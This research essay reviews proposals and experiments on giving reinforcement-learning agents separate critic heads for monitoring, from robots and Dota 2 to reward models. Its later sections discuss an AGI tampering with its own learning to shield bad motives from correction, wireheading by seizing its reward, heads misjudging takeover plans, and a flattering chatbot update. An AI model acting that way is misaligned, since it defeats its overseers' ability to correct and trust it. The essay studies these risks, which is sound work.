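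A difference between a head's readings for two plans can also come from a side effect. If there is a crumb on the way to the slippers, the food head reads 11 for fetching them and 10 for the sofa. The crumb counts in favour of the slippers, but the dog would have fetched them without it. To find out whether food is a motive, an observer has to take the food head out of the sum, compare the plans again, and see whether the dog would choose differently.

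### When the agent doesn't add

All these calculations assume that the agent adds up the values from its heads, and Byrnes thinks adding them would probably be a bad idea for an AGI. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* mentions two alternatives. An agent can require a minimum on one objective and maximise another, or combine the objectives with weights that change with the scores. In general, an agent can use any function that turns a list of values into one number.

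Suppose an AGI scores each plan by the lowest reading from its critic heads. Plan A gets 9 for progress on solar panels and 3 for honesty, and plan B gets 4 and 5. The AGI chooses B, by 4 to 3, although A would win by 12 to 9 if it added the readings. B's score of 4 is its solar panel reading, so raising its honesty reading from 5 to 6 would not change the score. But without the honesty head, the AGI would have chosen A. Because the honesty head decides the choice without contributing to the winning score, there is no sensible way to divide the 4 between the two heads.

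A threshold can make the reasons for a choice easier to state. If the AGI rejects every plan with an honesty score below 4 and then picks the remaining plan with the most progress, an engineer can report that A failed the honesty test and B was the best of the rest. But a small error near the threshold can change which plan is chosen. If the honesty head wrongly gave A 4.1 instead of 3, A would pass the test and win easily.

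Heads that predict averages are also less suited to rules that judge a plan by its lowest reading. Suppose a plan has two equally likely outcomes, one with 10 for progress and 0 for honesty, the other with 0 for progress and 10 for honesty. Both heads correctly predict an average of 5, so the lowest reading is 5, but the lowest score in either outcome is 0. Adding the readings doesn't cause this problem, because they total 10, as do the scores in each outcome.

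A critic head also can't show by itself whether a plan would exceed a limit on a running total, because it predicts only the future. Suppose a robot may take no more than 10 units of damage a day and has already taken 6. A plan that would add 5 more exceeds the limit, but the damage head outputs only −5, so the robot would have to track past damage separately.

Van Seijen and colleagues stopped simply adding the heads' values because the agent had trouble finishing levels of *Ms. Pac-Man*. When only a few pellets remained, the ghosts' values far outweighed the pellets'. They therefore rescaled the combined value of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1 before adding the ghosts' values. A pellet could then count for more when few others were left, even though its own head's output was the same.

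## What agents built with separate critics have shown

The *Ms. Pac-Man* agent's designers had little need for its heads' readings. Other engineers have built agents that make many predictions to store knowledge, follow a game or find mistakes in a design. Their results, mostly from 2011 to 2022, are better evidence of what a person can learn from the heads.

### Thousands of predictions on one robot

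In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) tested a system of many small learners, which they called demons, on a wheeled robot named the Critterbot. The robot had sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles, and for the temperature and current of its own motors. Each demon learned the answer to one question about the robot's future, such as how long the robot would take to stop if it braked now.

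A demon's question has four parts: a policy to assume, a signal to add up, a rule for when to stop adding, and a final amount to add at that point. For the braking question, the policy is to keep braking, the signal is 1 at every time step, the adding stops when the wheel is almost still, and the final amount is 0. The total is therefore the number of time steps until the robot stops. An ordinary critic is the special case in which the signal is the reward and the policy is the agent's own.

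These four parts serve as a label that is much more exact than a word such as "pain". Anyone can check a demon's prediction by having the robot follow the policy and adding up the signal. The robot spun and braked on carpet, then in the air, then on a wooden floor. After each change, the braking demon adjusted its prediction to the new stopping time.

Demons can also learn about policies the robot isn't following. In one test, eight demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps. When the researchers then let each demon control the robot, it performed almost as well as possible. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps to learn a similar skill, so learning all eight skills took about four times as long as learning one.

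The reported tests used between one and eight demons, but Sutton and colleagues also ran thousands in real time on laptop computers. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) write that their earlier work showed a mobile robot could accurately learn thousands of predictions in real time, provided the predictions all concerned the same policy. An agent's critic heads meet that condition if they all predict what the agent itself will do.

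Byrnes's idea of 30,000 monitoring-only heads therefore has a partial precedent. But Horde's signals came from sensors, whereas people would have to supply the signals for a head labelled "influence". The demons' predictions also did not affect the robot's decisions, except when the researchers let a single demon control it. Sutton and colleagues only suggested how a robot might combine the demons' answers, and considered this an important limitation.

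### Prediction heads in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The agent OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) found it hard to tell what the agent intended. A hero attacking a tower might be carrying out a plan to destroy it or just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

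They therefore added small networks that took the agent's internal memory as input. One predicted whether the team would win, another predicted how rich each hero would be at the end compared with its teammates, and a third predicted whether a hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. The training data came in pieces of about 30 seconds, and most ended long before anyone knew who had won. For those pieces, the network that predicted wins learned from its own prediction at the end of the piece, just as the dog's estimate for the hallway came from its estimate for the kitchen.

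OpenAI Five had only one value function, which predicted the total reward, including extra points for things like collecting resources. The added heads gave the researchers information about the game but did not divide that total into parts.

The researchers also stopped the errors of most of these heads from changing the rest of the network. The exception was the win head, which had a very small effect on it "for historical reasons". The wealth head still affected play, because the hand-written script that bought the team's items used its predictions to decide which heroes should pay for shared items. The researchers also used the win head to choose heroes before a match, after computing its prediction for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups. So to be sure that a head is used only for monitoring, an engineer has to check every program that uses its output as well as how the network learns.

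The readings followed the game. In the first match against the champions, the predicted chance of winning fell after about five minutes, when the agent unexpectedly lost three heroes. It reached 95% at about 18 minutes, after the agent's team killed three of the humans' heroes in a row.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), Raiman, Zhang and Wolski trained similar heads and found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. In one game, the heads predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In another, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy's base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Some predictions were wrong, as when a head predicted the death of a hero that narrowly escaped.

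Two of these heads came close to being critic heads, because they learned from parts of the agent's reward, namely the points for kills and the penalty for dying. They helped viewers tell an attack from an escape. But their time horizon was shorter than the agent's. The agent made 7.5 decisions a second, so the heads' discount factor of 1 − 1/900 corresponds to about two minutes, while the agent's factor of 1 − 1/6300 corresponds to 14 minutes. If a hero sacrificed itself to gain kills ten minutes later, the heads would show a likely death and almost no benefit.

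### Dividing the critic itself

MacGlashan and colleagues, at Sony AI, did divide the agent's own value. They wanted to help engineers find out why an agent was failing, since the usual method is to change something and train the agent again. Their recipe converts an existing actor-critic algorithm in three steps:

1. Give the Q-network one output for each reward component.
2. Update each output by the algorithm's usual rule, using only the reward from its own component.
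3. Add up the weighted outputs and use the total to improve the policy.

The researchers applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC) and called the resulting algorithm SAC-D. They tested it on eight standard simulations: a spacecraft landing on the moon, a two-legged robot on easy ground, the same robot on an obstacle course, and five other simulated bodies learning to move. All eight already calculated their reward by adding up components, so the researchers only had to make these visible to the agent. The spacecraft's reward had nine components, including penalties for crashing and for using its engines, and the two-legged robot's had four.

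The recipe alone did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because of the mistake in combining two critics that gave the roast too low a total. The researchers corrected that mistake.

The other cause was that a head with very large errors can dominate the training of the layers it shares with the other heads. The researchers added a method called CAGrad, which looks for the change that most helps whichever head would otherwise improve least. In practice, it gave less weight to heads with large errors.

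The problem was worst with a simulated four-legged "ant". The simulation ends early if the ant fails, but even an untrained ant rarely fails, so the agent had few examples to learn from. When the ant did fail, the agent received none of the rewards and penalties that the heads had predicted for the rest of the episode. If one head had predicted 50 for progress and another −40 for effort, their errors would be −50 and 40, while a single critic's error would be only −10 because the two largely cancel. The researchers suspected that this was why SAC performed better. When they changed the simulation so that it never ended early, SAC and SAC-D performed much more alike.

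With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall across the eight simulations, although its scores varied more. It did significantly better on the obstacle course. These results fit Byrnes's guess that separate rewards might help a network learn, but they can also make learning harder, as they did with the ant. MacGlashan and colleagues made no strong claim about when to expect an improvement.

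On the obstacle course, splitting the critic slowed training by 18%, from 174 steps a second for SAC to 142 for SAC-D without CAGrad. That is more than the few per cent Byrnes expected, but the networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units each, so the extra outputs took up a larger share of the computation than they would in a big network.

Adding CAGrad slowed training to 26 steps a second, almost seven times slower than SAC. At every training step, CAGrad computes a separate correction for each head and then solves an optimisation problem. The agent had only five heads, including the one for varied actions. The researchers used a general-purpose program to solve the problem and thought that other methods might be faster. CAGrad isn't needed after training, so reading the trained heads takes very little computation.

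### Faults the heads revealed

The first fault appeared when MacGlashan and colleagues compared the predictions of each head in the spacecraft agent with the rewards that later arrived. Near the end of a flight, all the predictions went flat. This was correct for most heads but wrong for the one for the landing reward, whose prediction should have kept rising as the reward came closer.

The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward. The agent's observations stayed the same during the wait, so they didn't indicate whether the reward was one step away or thirty. The researchers gave the agent a new input that recorded how long the spacecraft had been still. The typical error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predictions and actual returns rose from 0.52 to almost 1. A single critic's predictions would also have been wrong during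 the wait, but they would not have shown that only the landing component was affected.

The second fault was easier to spot. A crash only brings a penalty, so the crash head should never give a positive reading. But once the agent had learned to land, the head's readings wavered around zero and were sometimes positive. The problem was worst when the researchers had cut the agent's store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000. They corrected it by limiting the values the head could learn from and penalising positive predictions. The agent flew no better afterwards, but its readings made more sense.

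On the obstacle course, the two-legged robot often stood still early in training. A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty for falling long before the reward for moving forward. The head for forward progress predicted almost no reward, and a measure of each head's effect on the agent's choices showed that the penalty for falling dominated. The researchers reduced the weight on falling to 0.01, then raised it to nearly 1 over about a million training steps. With this change, the robot made more progress early in training.

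These are good examples of debugging, but they come from simulations that engineers already understood well. SAC-D eventually learned good policies for both the spacecraft and the robot without any of the repairs. The researchers could also check each reading against either the reward that arrived later or the knowledge that a crash can't be good.

### What non-experts learned from reward bars

Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested whether heads help people who know little about AI. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, they recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies.

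The agent had six critic heads, with labels such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged". The researchers showed the heads' outputs as bars, one for each type of reward. They also made saliency maps, which show which parts of a picture most affect a network's output. To make the maps, they altered one thing at a time, for example turning an ally into an enemy, and measured how much each head's output changed.

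One group of participants saw only the game, a second also saw the maps, a third also saw the bars, and a fourth saw the game with both. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Taken separately, the bars made a significant difference, while the effect of the maps was weaker and could more easily have been due to chance. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. The maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death; 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen the maps.

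But no group got better at predicting the agent over the 14 decisions, and which explanation helped depended on the situation. At one decision, every participant who had only the bars was wrong. The agent's choice depended on its own health, which none of the six labels covered. At three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to take everything they had seen into account, while people with neither could rely on simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

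### The "paranoid" agent

The bars also showed that the heads for harm to allies often gave very negative readings even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other choice. Anderson and colleagues called this paranoia.

Sarsa caused this because its forecasts include the random actions an agent takes during training. Nine in ten actions were random at first, and one in ten still was at the end of training. The forecasts therefore included allies the agent would hit by accident, but these accidents stopped after training.

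A small amount of randomness in an agent's actions can greatly change a head's prediction. Suppose that half the available targets are allies, so an agent that acts at random one time in ten attacks an ally in 5% of its turns. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, all the later turns of a very long game count as much as nine undiscounted turns, so the head would predict 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 attacks on allies. If each attack carried a penalty of 100 points, the head would predict −45 points even for an agent that would never choose to attack an ally.

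Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed the problem. All 8 were among the roughly half who had seen the bars, so the great majority of those who saw the bars still missed it. One of the eight wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid" of drawing a map full of allies.

That described the agent fairly well, because the agent chose whichever action had the highest total, and the mistaken penalty was part of that total. A longer life meant more imagined accidents, so the agent could have had a reason to prefer actions that would get it killed sooner. The study's highest-scoring participant described this kind of behaviour. In such a case, an engineer who dismissed the head's reading because the harm never happened would miss one of the agent's motives.

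### Judging an agent's priorities

In a later study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yael Septon and colleagues gave participants the easier task of judging which of two rewards an agent cared about more, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged agents that drove on a motorway and 159 judged agents that played Pac-Man.

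Each participant saw a few moments from an agent's behaviour. Some saw random moments, and others saw a policy summary, a selection of moments when the agent's choice made a large difference to its expected reward. Half the groups watched these as short videos, and the others saw still pictures with reward bars.

People who saw the bars without videos did better in both settings. The policy summaries helped only in Pac-Man, and combining them with the bars was no better overall than the bars alone. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and a policy summary judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and random moments. People with videos alone were right 26% of the time with the summary and 18% with random moments,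 both below the roughly one-third expected from guessing among the three answers.

The driving results are more convincing because the rewards that the researchers had set determined the correct answers. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the agents' priorities partly from the same kind of values that the bars displayed, which gave people who saw the bars an advantage. Septon and colleagues themselves suggested that the bars may have suited the task too well.

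This may also explain why the bars looked more useful than they had in the strategy game. Someone can rank an agent's priorities correctly without being able to predict what it will do next. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reported that researchers in the field had no agreed definition of an explanation and no standard way to evaluate one. A claim that critic heads make an agent "more understandable" therefore means little until someone specifies what the heads enable people to do.

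### When the reward will arrive

More recent work has tried to get more information out of each head. A pain head that reads −8 doesn't show whether the burn will come now or in a minute. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split such a number by time. Their method learns one value for the next step alone, another for the next two steps, another for the next three, and so on. The difference between neighbouring values gives the amount expected at each step:

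amount at step h = (value over h steps − value over h − 1 steps) ÷ (discount factor)^(h − 1)

If the pain head predicts a total of 0 over the next three steps and −8 over the next four, with no discounting, the predicted burn comes at the fourth step. The same method can predict the probability of an event, such as running out of fuel.

In one test, a simulated taxi had to collect a passenger and drop them off. Each move used one unit of fuel, and one move in ten failed because of traffic. Forecasts showed that with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and reach the destination at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and not collect the passenger until about step 18 or later. An ordinary value would have differed between the two states, but it wouldn't have shown that one unit of fuel changed the whole plan. The forecasts also showed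 that the taxi with 10 units could run out of fuel in heavy enough traffic, and the designers could increase the penalty for running out.

This method avoids the cause of the paranoid readings. It can learn from an exploring agent and still predict what the finished policy will do. On average, its predictions were very close to the correct probabilities, but errors reached about 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected, on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors for rejected actions matter because explaining a choice means comparing it with the alternatives. The researchers did not test whether the predictions helped people understand the taxi.

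Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) applied separate heads to a more practical problem in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*. They trained a group of agents to adjust virtual-reality video for a simulated wireless network, using a reward that combined delay, data rate and the share of data packets that arrived. The heads showed that packet delivery contributed most to good performance. The researchers then built agents that used the separate rewards to choose better actions, and the best of these reduced packet loss by up to 67.9% compared with an existing method. That method also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the heads.

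In all these systems, the designers wrote the reward components themselves or took the signals from sensors and game records. Separate heads are useful for debugging and require fairly few extra resources under those conditions, and in simulations where engineers can safely wait to see whether a reading was right.

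## Whether the labels survive learning

The crash head of the simulated spacecraft became less reliable after the agent learned to land, because the head then had few crashes to learn from. Its readings sometimes rose above zero, which the researchers noticed because they knew that a crash only ever brings a penalty. Engineers would have no such simple rule for checking a head labelled "honesty" on an AGI that had been learning for seven years.

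Label drift is a growing gap between a head's label and what the head responds to. It can happen even when the training signal fits the label perfectly, so it is a separate problem from having a signal that was ambiguous from the start. Byrnes expects some gap in any case. In *My AGI threat model*, he writes that the learned value function might differ from the reward function, then calls this an understatement and writes that it will.

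### The first cue that works

A head learns from its errors, so it stops learning once it has any cue that predicts its signal. Suppose the dog's owner always puts on an apron before making its dinner, which is worth 10. The food head predicts 5 from the apron after one evening, 7.5 after two, and eventually 10. Then the owner switches to tinned food. The sound of the tin opening is a better sign of dinner than the apron, but the head already predicts 10 when the apron appears, so its error is zero and it learns nothing about the tin.

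The same thing happens in blocking experiments on animals. Byrnes calls the tendency "Finders Keepers" because a head keeps the first good predictor it finds.

The food head's label looks accurate as long as the apron and dinner go together. But the head reads 0 when a neighbour opens the tin without an apron, just before a full meal, and 10 when the owner puts on the apron to paint a fence and no food comes. An AGI's deception head could fail in the same way if it learned from videos in which the liars hesitated. Once it relied on hesitation, it would probably learn little about false statements, and it could give a low reading for a lie that the AGI planned to tell fluently.

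Heads can also pick up a cue by accident. Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active when a signal arrives gets the credit for it. He retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love, and found out that evening that she was getting flu. The timing of the update also matters. If someone punches Byrnes in the back while he is thinking about last night's television, his brain has to register the punch before it updates the head for back pain. Otherwise he would expect a sore back whenever he thought about the programme.

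One defence is to restrict what a head can learn from. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the head for nausea may receive information about tastes but not sounds. An engineer could copy this and give the deception head no information about tone of voice. But a restriction can also rule out the true cause. The brother of one of Byrnes's readers ate mushrooms at a restaurant, got carsick on a mountain road a few hours later, and has hated mushrooms ever since, even though the road made him ill.

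The main reply is that surprises correct mistakes. When the neighbour opens the tin, the food head's error is 10, so with a learning rate of one half the sound of the tin immediately gets a value of 5. When the owner paints the fence, the apron's value falls from 10 to 5. After a few more such days, the head's values would reflect much more accurately what dinner depends on.

The correction requires the surprise to happen, though, and the agent's own choices affect whether it does. Someone who hates mushrooms doesn't eat them, so he never finds out that they don't make him sick. Similarly, an agent may never try a plan that a head wrongly rates as terrible. Pessimistic errors therefore tend to last longer than optimistic ones, which the agent discovers when it tries the plan and gets a worse result than predicted.

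With an AGI, there would also be situations that nobody can allow to happen. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, which also treats alignment as a problem about what a critic learns, uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from training to the domain in which an AI could take over. No prediction error has ever corrected a head's reading for a takeover plan, because the AI has never carried one out. If the head relies on the wrong cue there, the first correction would come only after the AI had acted on the plan, which is too late.

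### A head that supplies its own target

In Byrnes's model of the brain, while the innate circuitry defers to a head, that head is trained to predict its own output a fraction of a second later, say 0.3 seconds. A steady output of 50 therefore produces no more error than a steady output of 5.

A commenter pointed out that the reading doesn't have to be steady. If it rises and falls in a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds, each reading matches the one 0.3 seconds later, so the head's error is always zero, however fast or slowly it learns. Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero but doubted that a head would behave this way, because its output can change only if its inputs or the strength of its connections change.

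The commenter answered that real neurons can fire rhythmically when their input is constant, and gave a case that favours the wave. In this case, the innate circuitry briefly forces the signal to 1, defers for 0.3 seconds, briefly forces it to 0, defers again, and so on. A head with the right rhythm is correct at every override, whereas the best constant output, 0.5, is wrong each time.

Byrnes replied that having no error doesn't make a design good, and that people don't get goosebumps that come and go several times a second. A startled body also takes a while to settle, so the true signal could hardly alternate that quickly. The commenter suggested that epileptic seizures might be this kind of runaway oscillation. Byrnes thought seizures have many causes and can start in parts of the brain that don't make these predictions.

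He is probably right that the wave is unlikely, although he notes that he has only worked through his toy model in his head and hasn't simulated it. A wave would also be less worrying than a steady error for someone reading the heads, because a reading that flickered three times a second would be obvious, while a steady reading of 50 where the truth is 5 would look normal.

Overrides keep a steady reading accurate. Another reader asked why a head shouldn't output arbitrary values until just before an override and then switch to the right answer. The switch would be an error, because the later reading becomes the target for the earlier one. Byrnes argues that after enough repetitions, the head gives the right reading as soon as it has any clue to what is coming.

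That takes many overrides, and they may be rare. If the innate circuitry overrode a head for one second a week, the head would receive a ground-truth signal for about one second in 600,000. On Byrnes's account, David Burns's heads went uncorrected for about 15 minutes at the top of the ladder before an override.

Byrnes adds that Burns probably stayed on the ladder another 5 or 10 seconds, while the heads still predicted fear and his calm contradicted them. If someone had teleported him off the ladder as soon as the fear vanished, Byrnes would be much less confident of the cure. The brain might also replay the memory later and learn from it again. Either way, an override that lasts only an instant may not correct a head.

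An override isn't always independent of the heads. Byrnes thinks that innate circuitry produces laughter when it detects a certain mixture of excitement and calm, and that thoughts can supply both. For example, he can make himself laugh while lying alone in bed by thinking of something funny. In his model, the pleasure of laughing is a true signal that can train a head, even though nothing has happened outside his mind.

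Engineers can reduce the problem by using the standard rule for critics, which adds up future signals. Suppose the food head wrongly reads 10 in an empty garden where the dog never finds food. In Byrnes's version, the innate circuitry sends no signal, so it defers to the head's reading and the target stays at 10. Under the standard rule, the absence of food is a signal of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, slightly below the reading. With a learning rate of one half, each step multiplies the reading by 0.995, so the mistake halves in about 138 steps. This works for signals that a sensor measures continuously, but not for a head that depends on people's labels, because an unlabelled moment is not evidence that the AGI was honest.

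### When the world-model changes

The heads' inputs come from the world-model, and an AGI's world-model keeps changing. Byrnes suggests freezing a head before an AGI starts work. This fixes the weight on each input, but what the inputs represent can still change.

A small example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose the dog's world-model describes everything with two numbers. The bowl is (1, 0) and the slippers are (0, 1). The food head multiplies the first number by 7 and ignores the second, so it reads 7 for the bowl and 0 for the slippers. The engineers freeze it. The world-model then goes on learning and reorganises itself, as a network may do when it has new things to fit in:

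| | Old description | Food head | New description | Food head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | (1, 0) | 7 | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.2 |
| Slippers | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 5.6 |

The new descriptions distinguish the slippers from the bowl just as well as the old ones did, and the dog may know more about the house than before. But the frozen head now gives the slippers a higher reading for food than the bowl. The head's weights haven't changed, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal the error. Freezing the world-model as well would prevent this, but the AGI could then no longer learn.

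Concepts can also change in ways that leave no right answer about what a label refers to. *The technical alignment problem* gives the example of an AGI that wants to do whatever a particular person wants. At first it takes the person to be a single rational agent with consistent wishes. Later it learns that people have contradictory wishes that depend on the situation, and that their brains are made of neurons. The head still has the label "what my supervisor wants", but it isn't obvious what the label should now refer to. More labelled videos would help only if the people labelling them had settled that question.

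Byrnes has the same worry about a head for human flourishing. A powerful AGI that searched for the best match to a fixed idea of flourishing might prevent society from ever changing, since any change would make the match worse. It might also find that simulated people in a video game matched the idea better than anything it could achieve with real ones. He would like the concept to develop as the world changes, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls concept extrapolation, but he sees no source of truth about what flourishing would mean in a very different future.

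The alternative to freezing the heads is to let them keep learning, as they do in animals, so that they can adjust as the world-model changes. But the heads learn from the agent's experience, which the agent can influence through its actions.

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows from neuroscience papers that it would produce very intense feelings, but he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. Taking the drug would change his heads far more than reading about it, which has hardly changed them. So when he decides whether to try it, he also decides what his heads will later respond to. An AGI could make such decisions deliberately. It could avoid experiences that would correct a head, or seek out experiences that would push a head's readings in a direction the AGI preferred.

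An AGI might have a reason to interfere with its own learning. Byrnes distinguishes between an AGI that values obeying the law and one that values being the kind of AGI that values obeying the law. An AGI that valued obeying the law but disliked having that value would want to get rid of it. Even on a perfectly secure computer, it could choose what to think about while its heads were learning. People can do a weak version of this. Byrnes thinks that someone who hates an activity and wants to love it can probably manage to, with enough planning and self-awareness.

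He generally expects the two attitudes to agree, because wanting to obey the law leads to obeying it, and an agent that wants a result tends to want its cause. That makes deliberate tampering less likely for an AGI that starts with good motives, but it also means an AGI with bad motives will tend to protect them from correction.

### Information that doesn't belong to the label

Heads that share a network can carry more information than their labels suggest, though the best evidence comes from a different kind of system. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that must predict a list of named concepts before giving an answer. For example, a network that grades knee arthritis first rates X-ray features such as bone spurs, then works out the grade from those ratings alone. A doctor who disagrees with a rating can change it and see how the grade changes.

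The design does not guarantee that the network relies only on the listed concepts, though it appears to. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that the ratings contained information beyond the named concepts, which researchers call leakage, and that the obvious remedies did not fully remove it.

Leakage is possible because a rating is a number with many decimal places. Suppose a food head should output 7 for the kitchen, but outputs 7.02 when the owner is at home and 7.00 when the owner is out. The squared error is only 0.0004, so training on food does little to remove the difference. A later layer that subtracts 7 and multiplies the result by 50 gets 1 when the owner is at home and 0 otherwise. The head still predicts food accurately, but another part of the system is using it to detect whether the owner is at home.

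*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of leakage. One measures how much extra information the concepts carry about the final answer, and the other how much they carry about each other. Both predicted well how a model would behave when someone changed its ratings by hand. The researchers also tested concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, and found substantial leakage whatever settings they chose.

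Byrnes's design is less exposed to the first kind of leakage. In a concept bottleneck model, a learned layer turns the ratings into an answer, and engineers often train the whole network together, so correcting errors in the answer also changes the ratings. Byrnes wants people to write a simple rule for combining the heads, and each head learns only from its own signal. A fixed sum can't single out the second decimal place of one head's output and amplify it. This protection disappears if engineers replace the rule with a learned one, or let errors from the policy flow back into the heads.

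Leakage between heads is harder to avoid, because signals often occur together. If the dog usually gets praise and food from the same person, both heads will learn to use that person as a cue, and shared layers make this easy. The praise head may then respond when the dog expects food.

Something similar happens in language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network trained on people's ratings to score the chatbot's replies. Most reward models give a single score, but some give several, with names such as "helpfulness" and "correctness". These scores are learned from raters' judgments, so they resemble the heads Byrnes would train on labelled videos more than heads trained on innate signals.

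Haoxiang Wang and colleagues (2024) built one with 19 scores in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Most of the scores tended to be higher for longer replies, including scores whose names had nothing to do with length. The researchers corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the score for verbosity:

corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

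They chose λ separately for each score so that, on a reference set of replies, the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. They could do this because they suspected that length was influencing the scores and had a verbosity score to measure it. An engineer can't subtract an influence that nobody has thought of, and a correction that works on one set of replies may not work on another.

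In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one overall score and several named scores on the same network. The named scores made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar kinds of material. Training with the overall score also improved the named scores, which were often weak on their own because detailed ratings are scarce. This supports Byrnes's guess that separate signals can help a network learn. But it also means that people's preferences between replies helped shape the features behind a score labelled "correctness". Better predictions of the raters' scores would therefore not show that the named scores had become purer measures of what their labels describe.

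### Plans that the heads misjudge

The errors described so far arise without any search for them. But when an agent chooses between plans, it in effect searches for errors, because it prefers plans with high scores and an error can raise a plan's score.

Suppose an AGI considers 100 plans, each with a true value of 5. Its critic's errors follow a bell curve, average zero, and are typically about 1 in size. An engineer who checked random plans would find the critic unbiased. But the AGI picks the plan its critic rates highest, and that rating will average about 7.5. With 10,000 plans, it will average nearly 8.9. The chosen plan is still worth 5, so the more plans the AGI considers, the more its critic overrates the one it picks.

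Learning makes this worse, because it also reinforces thoughts that scored well by mistake. Byrnes writes that the Thought Generator and the Thought Assessors are in a sense adversaries, since they learn from different signals. When a boss once yelled at him, he very much did not want to cry, but his Thought Assessors treated it as an appropriate time for crying, and he cried.

In that case the heads won. He suspects evolution kept them out of direct voluntary control because an animal that could set its own heads would soon stop responding to what mattered for its survival. Indirect control is still possible, as when he brings on tears by imagining kittens in the rain. An AGI might control its heads more easily if it could access its own software and change their settings.

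Language models give some evidence of what selection does to several scores at once. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that combined simpler reward models. Each score was a useful guide up to a point, beyond which raising it further made the replies worse. That point depended on how strongly the scores correlated with each other, so testing each score separately would not have located it. They therefore kept each score from passing its point during training.

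In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Anyone who had labelled the new signal "user satisfaction" would have seen it go up, but the signal measured users' ratings, and flattery was one way to raise them.

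Monitoring-only heads are not under direct pressure, because the agent gains nothing from a high or low reading on them. If such a head's errors are unrelated to the critic's, choosing the best of 100 plans leaves the head unbiased. But the two may share layers and make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 and the same typical size, the monitoring head will overrate the chosen plan by about 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on average.

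These heads can also learn the wrong cue, become inaccurate as the world-model changes, or pick up information from neighbouring heads. They would train on their own outputs if engineers gave them Byrnes's kind of target. Their readings stay out of the agent's rewards only as long as people don't act on them systematically. If engineers retrain the AGI every time the "influence" head gives a high reading, they reward it for plans that get a low reading from that head.

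### Accuracy and wireheading

Byrnes doesn't want the heads to predict their signals as accurately as possible, even though he thinks trusting the heads of a very powerful AGI is essentially the problem of inner alignment.

His reason is wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. They pressed it without stopping to eat or rest until they collapsed. An AGI could do the equivalent by breaking into its own software and setting its reward to the maximum. A critic that predicted reward with complete accuracy would give this plan the highest score. If the critic did not score the plan highly, it would be wrong about reward, which is what inner misalignment means.

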